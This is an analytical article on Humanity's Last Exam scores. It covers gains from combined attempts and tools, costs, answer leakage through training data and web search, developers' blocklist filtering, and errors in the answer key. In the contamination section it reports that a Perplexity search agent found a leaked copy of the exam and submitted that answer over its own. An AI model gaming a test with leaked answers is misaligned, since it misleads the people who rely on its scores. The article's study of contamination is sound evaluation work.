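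All these differences except Deep Think's are larger than chance would explain. All of them are much smaller than the jump from 40% to 90.5% in the voting example, because extra attempts don't help on questions that a model always or never gets right. If eight attempts raised accuracy from 40% to 90.5% on some questions and changed nothing on the others, the first group would need to be only 12% of the total to produce Kimi K2 Thinking's gain of 6.1 points. The true share could be higher if combining answers also made some correct ones wrong, but repeated attempts evidently leave most of a model's results unchanged.

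These gains are usually smaller than those from tools, which added 7 to 17 points to most leading models. For OpenAI's models, the two also seem to reinforce each other. GPT-5.4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 2.9 points without tools (42.7% to 39.8%) and by 6.6 with them. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 2.1 points without tools and 4.5 with them. This may be because separate attempts search differently, and an answer supported by a good source is easier to recognise as correct. Deep Think's lead, however, is larger without tools (4.0 points) than with them (2.0).

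#### Which model to compare with Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google announced an upgraded Deep Think that scored 48.4% without tools. According to Google DeepMind's description, the mode is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later. That model scored 44.4% by itself, so Deep Think added 4.0 points. The results table on the same page instead compares Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 37.5%, a difference of 10.9 points.

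The first version of Deep Think supports the smaller estimate. Google released it in December 2025 for use with Gemini 3 Pro, and it scored 41.0% without tools, 3.5 points more than the standard model. Between December and February, Deep Think's score rose by 7.4 points and the standard model's by 6.9. The better underlying model can therefore explain nearly all of Deep Think's improvement.

#### Grok 4 Heavy's two scores

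xAI announced Grok 4 Heavy as the first model to score 50% on HLE. The claim refers to its 50.7% on the text-only subset; it scored 44.4% on the full set. These two scores are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Grok 4 Heavy answered only about 5% of the 342 image questions correctly. The standard Grok 4 answered about 80 of them correctly, or 23%, based on its full-set score of 38.6% and a text-only score of 41.0% that Moonshot AI attributes to xAI.

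Extra attempts are unlikely to make a model that much worse at reading images. More likely, xAI used more computation or different settings for the text-only run. If so, the system that scored 44.4% would have scored below 50.7% on text.

### What the extra attempts cost

OpenAI's prices give the clearest idea of the expense. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each cost twelve times as much per token as the standard version, for both input and output. A million output tokens cost $14 with GPT-5.2 and $168 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and $15 with GPT-5.4 and $180 with GPT-5.4 Pro. The ratio per question could be higher or lower, because OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens each version used on HLE.

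Waiting for the next model was a much cheaper way to get the same improvement. OpenAI's standard model rose from 45.5% to 52.1% with tools between December 2025 and March 2026, and that gain of 6.6 points equals GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, a difference that could be due to chance, at less than a tenth of the price per output token.

Other developers' results follow the same pattern. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%, higher than any standard model on the full set until Gemini 3 Pro reached 45.8% four months later. Combining attempts gives users the accuracy that a newer model will soon reach in a single attempt. This may be worth the money for a difficult scientific question, but probably isn't for everyday use.

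### Systems built from several companies' models

Zoom, which doesn't train the largest kind of language model, combines other companies' models in what it calls a federated system. The system scored 48.1% with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 53.0% after GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5. *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam* (Huang, 2025) outlines the design. The models generate lines of reasoning, critique one another's and refine them, and a final check takes into account everything they have produced. Zoom also has a program called Z-scorer that selects or improves answers. Huang, Zoom's chief technology officer, doesn't say how many times the system calls each model or what a question costs.

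Judging by the two scores, a system like this seems to work best when its models are about equally good. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8% alone and GPT-5 scored 35.2%, and the combination scored 2.3 points higher than Gemini alone. In the second, GPT-5.2 scored 45.5%, almost the same as Gemini, and the combination scored 7.2 points higher than Gemini alone. A much weaker model can seldom correct the stronger one and may lead it to abandon a right answer. Zoom may also have improved the workflow between the two tests, which were announced 19 days apart, so the new model may not account for the whole increase.

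The gain from combining models also depends on the task. On DeepSearchQA, a Google test that asks for complete lists of answers, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro together scored 76.3%, according to Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI*. GPT-5 alone scored 59.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 56.6%. The pair gained 16.9 points over GPT-5 alone, compared with a gain of 2.3 points on HLE. Two models can each find part of a list and combine the parts, but most HLE questions have one short answer, so when the models disagree, at least one must be wrong.

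Poetiq, a company with a team of seven, scored 55.0% in February 2026. The Indie Feed's *The Age of AI* (2026) puts the cost of adapting Poetiq's system to the exam at under $100,000. That figure excludes the cost of running the system on each question. Anthropic had announced a score of 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 five days earlier, and Poetiq's 1.9-point lead is within the margin of error.

TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes how Poetiq's system handled ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Instead of taking a vote, the system prompted an existing model for a solution, checked the result and used what it learned to improve the next attempt, stopping once it judged the answer good enough. It needed fewer than two requests per puzzle on average. HLE may require more requests because most of its questions come with nothing to test an answer against, whereas a program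 can test a proposed puzzle rule on the worked examples supplied with the puzzle.

### How far outsiders have checked the scores

All the scores for tool-using systems in this section come from the companies that built the systems. Zoom doesn't repeat the tests for its leaderboard, so a listing there is not a second measurement.

On Scale's main board, GPT-5 Pro scored 31.64% without tools, 6.3 points more than GPT-5. This outside result is close to the 6.8-point gain that OpenAI reported with tools, and it makes gains of similar size for the other versions easier to believe. Anyone can also check Kimi K2 Thinking's result by downloading the model and running it eight times on each question. Zoom's 53.0% is harder to confirm because it comes from a research system that customers can't use.

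A score from Sup AI (2025) deserves more doubt. On 10 December 2025, the same day that Zoom announced a record of 48.1%, Sup AI announced 52.15% for its own combination of several models. No whole number of correct answers out of 2,500 or 2,158 gives 52.15%, so Sup AI must have tested a different number of questions or averaged several runs. If it used only part of the exam, the score isn't comparable with Zoom's. Sup AI says in its press release that HLE's organisers had not endorsed the result.

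### Did models pass 50% by the end of 2025?

When the exam came out, Phan and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of 2025, a remark that Live Science quoted a year later. They didn't specify whether the models could use tools or combine attempts. These were the best full-set scores on 31 December 2025 under each set of conditions:

| Conditions | Best system | Accuracy (%) | Above 50%? |
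|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | No |
| Combined attempts, no tools | Gemini 3 Deep Think, first version | 41.0 | No |
| One attempt, with tools | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 | No |
| Combined attempts by one company's model, with tools | GPT-5.2 Pro | 50.0 | Too close to tell |
| Several companies' models, with tools | Zoom's system | 53.0 | Yes |

Google's Deep Research agent, which Zoom lists at 46.4%, would not change the third verdict. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 50.0% is almost exactly half. If it comes from one run on all 2,500 questions, the model answered 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 correctly, which all round to 50.0%, and only 1,251 is more than half. Zoom's 53.0% is clearly above half, with a margin of error of about two points, but Zoom announced it only two days before the deadline.

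On the text-only subset, Grok 4 Heavy had already scored 50.7% in July, and Kimi K2 Thinking Heavy scored 51.0% in November. Both scores are within the margin of error of 50%, and both exclude the image questions, on which models tend to do worse.

The fairest comparison uses Phan and colleagues' own conditions of one attempt and no tools, under which the best model was 12.5 points short. The shortfall shows that progress was slower than they had allowed for, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because they had called the outcome plausible rather than likely. The delay was brief. Kimi K2.5 scored 50.2% with tools and a single attempt on 27 January 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% without tools in April.

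## Leaked questions and answers found online

HLE's 2,500 public questions and their answers are online, so a model's score can rise without a gain in ability. The questions may enter a model's training data, a model with web search may find the answers on a page about the exam, or a developer may tune its models for this kind of exam. Two studies have measured the effect of web search on HLE. One implies that leaked answers added about half a point to a score, and the other put the effect at up to four points, which is probably too high. No published study appears to have tested whether models have memorised HLE's questions, and the organisers have released no scores on their private questions.

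### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and has an accuracy of p on the rest. Then:

score = m + (1 − m) × p

A model that would score 40% without memorised answers would score 41.8% if it had memorised 3% of the answers. That 1.8-point gain is enough to change the order of two closely matched models. But to get from o1's 8.0% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.4% by memory alone, a model would need to have memorised 40% of the exam, or about 990 answers.

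*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes such leaks from "benchmaxxing", which means optimising for a test without training on its questions, for example by writing similar ones or tuning the answer format. Benchmaxxing is harder to judge because practice on similar questions can also teach a model something useful.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways a model can get help with an answer. The model's training data may contain the question itself, the document the question is based on, a later event or discovery that settled the answer, or many questions built on the same pattern. The model can also find the answer during the test.

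The organisers of HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research. Once the researchers publish, newer models can learn the answers from their papers. These models know more than their predecessors, so their higher scores are fair if the exam is meant to measure knowledge, but misleading if it is meant to measure reasoning.

### The removal of searchable questions

Before fixing the final set in April 2025, the organisers looked for questions that a web search could answer. Scale AI describes the procedure on its leaderboard page. The organisers gave the questions to models with and without search, using versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and the Sonar models from the search company Perplexity. They flagged any question that a model answered correctly only with search. People then checked each flagged question and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

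Suppose a question asks when an obscure monastery was founded, and a model gets the year right only with search. The question is removed if the year appears on the first page the reviewer opens, but it can stay if the model had to compare several sources to settle the date.

Model scores were similar before and after the change. This shows very little about whether the removal worked, because the models were tested without tools and a model had already missed the flagged questions when answering without search. Removing 100 missed questions from 2,700 would raise a score of 8.0% to only 8.3%. Comparing scores with tools before and after the change would be useful, but the organisers didn't publish that comparison.

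The procedure also depended on how well the models of early 2025 could search. Later models search much better and may find answers that GPT-4o could not. The organisers also couldn't check for answers on pages that didn't exist yet, such as copies of the exam that people uploaded afterwards.

### Post-release models and private questions

The *Nature* table lists models released after the benchmark in a separate block. This was a useful warning when there were five older models and three newer ones. By early 2026, the developers of every leading model could have seen the questions, so the label no longer distinguished those models from one another.

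The private questions could provide a much better check, but Scale AI reported no results on them in March 2026 and still none in November. No developer or outside tester appears to have published any either.

Even if results on a small private set were published, they would reveal only large leaks. With 500 private questions and a model that scores around 45%, the margin of error on the difference between the public and private scores would be 4.8 points, so a leak that added two or three points would be indistinguishable from chance.

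Testing also puts the private questions at risk, since an evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required permission to retain data from the tests. The foundation did not want to expose its private questions. HLE's organisers face the same problem with any model they can't run themselves. In September 2026 they also moved some private questions into a revised version of the exam, which leaves fewer for comparison.

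A private set guards against only one of the five routes. Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping a question secret doesn't prevent a model from training on the published material behind it or on similar questions.

### Have models memorised the exam?

Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data. HLE includes a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and delete copies of the exam. The search misses any copy that lacks the string. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies of HLE from which other people had removed it. The *Benchmark Contamination* page of an online guide to Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview describes some leakage as inevitable despite the company's filters.

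*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) combined three methods to look for memorised questions in MMLU, an older test: searching the web for the questions, changing their wording to see whether accuracy fell, and checking whether models could reconstruct them. The results depended heavily on the method. The web search classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, while 72.5% triggered signs of memorisation across six leading models.

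*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter test on four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. If it then produced other questions from the same benchmark with the correct answers, it had almost certainly seen them in training. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 34.6% of the questions in the main GPQA set, while the other three models reproduced none.

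When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last. The averages of two other models fell by only 1.3 and 1.5 points. HLE was not among the 20 tests, but the GPQA result shows that a very large leak is possible and that many models don't have one. Researchers can't easily repeat the experiment on the models at the top of HLE's leaderboards, because their developers don't release the base models.

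The HLE scores of gpt-oss-120b, a model from August 2025, offer some indirect evidence that most of its correct answers were not memorised. A memorised answer should require little reasoning, yet the model scored 5.2% at its low reasoning setting and 14.9% at its high one. Even if every correct answer at the low setting came from memory, that would account for only about a third of the higher score. This is not proof, because longer reasoning may help a model recall an answer it has half memorised. The result also doesn't show whether the leading models of 2026 memorised answers.

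### How often search finds the answers

Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on HLE in May and June 2025. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. Users have to obtain access to the official copy there, but anyone with access can upload an open copy.

| Agent | Questions with a usable result | Questions for which it retrieved a copy | Share (%) |
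|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.36 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.44 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.36 |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of HLE and submitted that one instead. Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on questions for which it had retrieved a copy than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher.

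Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. They make up 3.4% of the exam, so the effect on the whole score is about half a point (0.034 × 15).

That figure covers only the leaks that were detected. The detection program flagged a page if its address contained both "huggingface" and "hle", and the published code misses "HLE" in capitals and copies named after the exam's full title. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models with their own search tools almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the half-point figure doesn't apply directly to the scores their developers announced.

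In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face. They gave 149 biology, chemistry and medicine questions from HLE to Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, and checked whether the pages it opened contained the question and its answer. They also recorded whether its searches returned any suspicious links, such as those to sites that host datasets or exam questions.

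| Condition | Questions | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web search | 149 | 23 | 15.4 |
| With web search | 149 | 37 | 24.8 |
| With search, no suspicious link | 77 | 16 | 20.8 |
| With search, at least one suspicious link | 72 | 21 | 29.2 |
| With search, question and answer on a page it opened | 3 | 3 | 100.0 |

Wang and colleagues compare the overall score of 24.8% with the 20.8% on questions without a suspicious link, and estimate that the score was inflated by up to 4%. This assumes that questions with and without such links are equally hard. Both groups are also small. The margin of error on the 8.4-point difference between them is nearly 14 points, so chance could explain it. A link to a dataset site also helps a model only if it leads to the answer.

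The three questions with exposed answers give a firmer estimate. If the agent would otherwise have missed all three, its score would have been 34 out of 149, or 22.8%, which is two percentage points lower. Search added 14 correct answers, so the exposed answers account for at most about a fifth of the gain. But the detector may have missed some cases, since it found 83.3% of the leaks on a different medical test where people checked its results.

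HLE's answers seem to have leaked much less than those of older tests. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions from 2022, the same agent found exposed answers to about a quarter of the questions. People have had years to copy MedMCQA's questions and answers onto revision sites and forums, and the same could happen to HLE.

### How developers filter searches

Anthropic has described its search filtering in unusual detail. For Claude Opus 4.6, it blocked any page whose address contained one of 27 patterns, ignoring slashes and capitalization. The filter applied both to search results and to addresses the model tried to open directly.

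The list blocks all of Hugging Face, Scale's website and HLE's own site. It also blocks any address that contains "last-exam" or "hle-exam", several sites where students share answers and course notes, and individual pages such as the HLE preprint, a post on X and a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News.

After the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcript of every attempt and flagged those in which Opus 4.6 might have found an answer on a page about HLE. Anthropic's staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and changed the grade to "incorrect" where they confirmed a leak.

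*Glasseek* (2026), a published method for training and testing search agents, also blocks searches and results that contain the name of a test or a known source of leaks. Its developers used similar patterns to find leaks in existing agents, then had a language model check whether a page really matched the question. Several leading open agents became noticeably less accurate with the filters on, although this was on a BrowseComp-type test, not HLE.

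Anthropic later improved its check for leaked answers and corrected several scores. It lists the changes for Claude Opus 4.6 in that model's system card and those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Test with tools | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.97 | 83.73 |
| BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 with several agents | 86.81 | 86.57 |
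| BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.72 | 74.01 |
| BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with several agents | 82.62 | 82.07 |

All the corrections are under one point. They probably overstate the effect of the newly found cases, because Anthropic marked those answers wrong without giving the model another try, and it might have solved some of the questions without the leaked answers. But the "before" scores already reflected the blocklist and the first review. Anthropic's system card has no HLE score without any filtering, so the table doesn't show the filters' total effect.

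Zoom marks the systems on its leaderboard whose developers mention some form of filtering. Of the ten single-attempt systems from February 2025 to March 2026 compared earlier, only OpenAI's deep research and Grok 4 lack the mark. OpenAI announced the deep research score ten days after HLE's release, so copies had little time to spread. Grok 4 may have had a filter that xAI didn't mention. Tools added 13.2 points to Grok 4's score and 13.0 to Claude Opus 4.6's, even though Claude had strict filtering. If leaked answers explained most of the gain from tools, Claude's gain should have been much smaller.

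### Why blocking Hugging Face is not enough

Only two of Anthropic's 27 patterns refer to Hugging Face. The others cover preprints, blogs, news articles and study sites, any of which may reproduce a few questions with their answers. For instance, the Stanford AIMS Lab has a page of HLE results that includes sample questions and several models' answers to them. Such a page can help a model that finds it during a test.

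To test how much the rest of the web mattered, Han and colleagues limited the Perplexity agents to pages from before HLE's release. Scores were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for Sonar Deep Research. They were still well above the scores without search, so much of the benefit came from pages too old to contain copies of the exam. Blocking Hugging Face alone caused only a modest drop.

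Some of the newer pages may have helped because they discussed HLE, and others because they contained new research. The date filter was also imperfect because some pages have no date. The experiment therefore shows that newer pages raised the scores, but not how many of them contained leaked answers.

A blocklist goes out of date as people upload new copies. Anthropic's list didn't cover GitHub, another site where people share datasets. A blocklist can also be too broad. Blocking an entire study site may remove legitimate course notes and lower a score unfairly. Han and colleagues recommend several protections, including filtering sources, searching every retrieved page for the exact question, and reviewing the transcripts. They also want developers to publish their filters and test records.

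### "Cramming for the exam"

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue more broadly that developers optimise their models for leaderboards and are "essentially cramming for the exam", an objection that would apply even if no answers had leaked. Studying for a test builds understanding in people, they write, but a model only gets better at that test. In their view, the rise to 38.3% by January 2026 showed that models had improved at the kinds of questions HLE contains, not that they were approaching human intelligence.

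There is evidence of such fitting in programming. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from an existing coding test and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. Most of both models' ability still carried over to the changed tasks.

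Models have also improved on tests newer than HLE, which is the main reply to Riemer and Peter. The tool-free score on HLE rose from 40.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 56.8% with Claude Mythos Preview. The score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with new problems every year, rose from 42.3% to 97.6%, according to the *Overview* page of the online guide to Anthropic's results. The problems were at most a few months old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so they had little time to enter its training data. The contest also requires full proofs, so tuning a model only to produce HLE's short answers would help it little there.

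This is strong evidence that the gains are not confined to HLE, at least in mathematics. It doesn't settle whether models have improved as much in classics or chemistry. Part of the objection also remains, because an olympiad is another exam with well-defined problems, and success there doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's or a lawyer's job.

A more direct check for HLE would be to change the names and numbers in its questions, work out the new answers and compare each model's scores on the two versions. Angulo and colleagues recommend this approach for tests in general. It would suit HLE's mathematics questions best, although an expert would need to confirm each new answer.

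## Errors in the answer key and the highest reachable score

Some of HLE's reference answers are wrong, and a model that answers those questions correctly gets no credit. In the organisers' audit, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answer key. If all the disputed answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. An outside audit of the biology and chemistry questions found nearly twice that rate of doubtful answers. Researchers at Alibaba have since corrected many of the faulty questions, which raised leading models' scores by 7 to 12 points without changing their overall order.

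### How wrong answers got into the exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full. Screening questions with language models also raised the share of wrong answers in the answer key, since a question that every model "fails" may have a wrong key.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the screening models solve 80% of the other 950. Screening removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model seldom makes the same mistake as the question writer. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to 21%. The real screening was about as strict: roughly 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed.

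After the release, Scale AI offered a bounty for reports of errors that made a question invalid or its answer wrong. The organisers checked each report, consulted the question's writer where appropriate, and removed the confirmed errors before finalising the question set. The programme ended on 21 March 2025, less than two months after the exam came out. It could catch only mistakes that someone with the right expertise noticed in that time.

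### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticed errors in them. It then had a team of experts check the answers and their explanations. In July 2025 it reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only answers in these subjects conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as combining human review with AI-backed analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

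The margin of 3.7 points looks too narrow. HLE has about 450 biology and chemistry questions, including those with images, and even a sample of that size would have a 95% margin of 4.2 points. A sample of 150 would have a standard error of 3.7 points, so FutureHouse may have given one standard error instead of the 95% margin. In that case the 95% range would run from about 22% to 36%.

An answer that conflicts with published research isn't necessarily wrong, since papers can contradict one another and a contributor may know of a newer result. Other questions are doubtful because of their wording. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a comment on Hacker News, Metacelsus quoted one that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, element 118. Physicists have made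 only a handful of oganesson atoms, each decaying within about a millisecond, and calculations suggest that in bulk it would be a solid. A chemist could reasonably answer radon, the rarest noble gas that occurs naturally. Metacelsus thought the question writers had aimed for "gotchas" instead of depth.

### The organisers' estimates and their reply

The organisers ran two audits of 200 questions each before the release. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the organisers and the question's writer discussed it until they agreed.

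The organisers used the first audit to look for types of question that often had errors, such as open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounding, and submissions from contributors whose questions reviewers had often rejected. They removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then audited a new sample of 200 questions. From that sample they estimated a final disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set, a rate they describe as typical of well-known machine learning tests. The margin of error is about five points.

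After FutureHouse's criticism, the organisers also arranged a review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how they counted disagreement.

The number of reviewers matters. Suppose three reviewers read every question, and each wrongly rejects 5% of the sound answers. If their mistakes are independent, at least one reviewer will object to 14.3% of the sound answers (1 − 0.95³), but two or more will object to only 0.7%. The organisers saw this kind of mistake in several cases, where one reviewer knew of a fact the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer in the key.

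Their approach may also err in the other direction and miss some wrong answers, because the question's writer takes part in the discussion, usually knows the topic better than the auditors, and has a reason to defend the question.

The organisers give two further reasons why outsiders might reject a sound answer. First, some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. This explains why reviewers disagree, but it also means that few people outside the contributor's laboratory can tell whether the key is right. Second, some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for the best answer to an open question. This point is fair, although only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice.

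A later check of physics questions supports the organisers' overall figure. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 text-only questions that had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning. The reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense in 16 of them, or 16%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The researchers later dropped 11 other questions, some because the problem was ill-posed or contradicted itself, so the share of unusable questions was somewhat higher than the share of wrong answers.

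### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most extensive revision so far. The team separately examined the statement, reference answer and written explanation of each of the 2,500 questions.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each part, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then compared the experts' verdicts with the models' answers. They accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that both the statement and the answer were sound. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed corrections to the faulty questions, models suggested further ones, and internal experts chose the final version. The result has three parts:

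| Group | Questions | Share of the exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27 |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46 |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28 |

Some of the questions in that 73% of the exam may have had correct answers. Zhai and colleagues revised only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle the answer. Engineering, the humanities and "other" make up 22% of the exam, about 550 questions, and many of these probably ended up in the uncertain group because nobody on the project could confirm them.

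Some revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores. Score changes give a rough estimate of how many revisions changed the statement or the answer. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.94 points on the text-only questions whose statement or answer had changed, and 7.78 points on all text-only questions. Since its score could change only on those questions, they must make up 7.78 / 29.94, or 26%, of the text-only set. The scores of most other models give the same share. If it also holds for questions with images, about 650 of the 1,143 revisions changed the statement or the answer, and the other 490 or so changed only the explanation.

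Even the 26% includes minor repairs. In computer science, 94.6% of the defects in question statements were errors of notation or terminology. Defects in the answers were more serious, and the most common in every subject was a plainly incorrect answer, which accounted for about 70% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

One of the corrected questions asks for the dimension of a space in projective geometry, as a formula in n. A standard relation called the Euler sequence gives the dimension as

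(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

The formula in the original key did not match this even for small values of n. Another correction is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question asks how often the larger model accepts a proposal if the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer hardware introduces small numerical differences between the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, though an engineer might still defend the original.

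#### Effect on scores and on the order of models

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions, averaging five runs per question, but their results table includes only seven. The figures below are percentages. The last two columns cover only questions whose statement or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, HLE-Verified | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
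|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions, though DeepSeek's overall gain in the table is 11.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical original scores. This may be a copying error, because the gain stated for the Qwen model in the paper's text implies an original score of 29.3%.

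On the whole exam, the order of the models stayed the same, apart from the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but the gaps changed. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points before the corrections and 4.9 points after. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

The weaker models did surprisingly well on the corrected questions. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 43% of them correctly but only about 24% of the unchanged ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 48% on both. One likely reason is the original screening, which rejected questions that models answered correctly. An easy question could pass if its key was wrong, and models could then score on it once the key was corrected. The use of models in the revision may also have raised scores, since other models are likely to give the same answer that one model suggested as a correction. Experts made the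 final decisions, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

Alibaba also has an interest in the results, because its Qwen team co-wrote the paper and builds two of the eight models tested. There is no sign that the results were skewed towards Alibaba's models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained between 8 and 9 points, about as much as the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. A comparison by people with no model in the test would still be more convincing.

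Wrong answers in the key could also help detect memorisation, since a model that had memorised the key would repeat its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the original key on 20% and 19% of the changed questions, while GPT-5.2, which did best after the corrections, matched it on 14%. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because many of these questions had a faulty statement but a correct original answer. A test using only questions whose original answer was plainly wrong would be much more informative.

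Other researchers have started to use the questions that Alibaba accepted unchanged. Because of the flaws in the original exam, *ODSA* (2026), a study of ways to combine several attempts at a question, drew its 50-question sample from the 575 accepted questions without images.

### The highest reachable score

A short formula shows how a faulty key affects a score. Let f be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the share of faulty questions on which its answer happens to match the wrong key. The reported score s is then:

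s = (1 − f)a + fm

Solving for a gives:

a = (s − fm) / (1 − f)

The score reported for Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026 was 38.3%. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one, its accuracy on the remaining questions is 38.3 / 0.846, or 45.3%. If 30% are wrong, its accuracy on the remaining questions is 38.3 / 0.7, or 54.7%.

A perfect model never gives a wrong answer, so its a is 100%, its m is zero, and the highest score it can reach is 1 − f. The table shows the same calculation for several models.

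| Model | Reported score (%) | Accuracy on sound questions if f = 15.4% (%) | Accuracy on sound questions if f = 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | 45.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 54.3 | 65.6 |
| Perfect model | 84.6 or 70.0 | 100 | 100 |

The value of m makes little difference at these rates. With f at 15.4%, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on sound questions would be 45.3% if it matched none of the key's wrong answers and 43.5% if it matched 10% of them.

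The ceiling of 70% is probably too low. It comes from applying FutureHouse's 29% error rate to the whole exam, although FutureHouse checked only biology and chemistry, which make up 18% of it. Using 29% for those subjects and 15.4% for the rest gives an overall f of 17.8% and a ceiling of about 82%. HLE-Verified found that 26% of the text-only questions needed a change to the statement or the answer, so the ceiling could be lower than 82%. But a model can often answer a question correctly despite a typesetting error, so not all of the 26% count towards f. The uncertain questions could raise f again if many of their keys are wrong.

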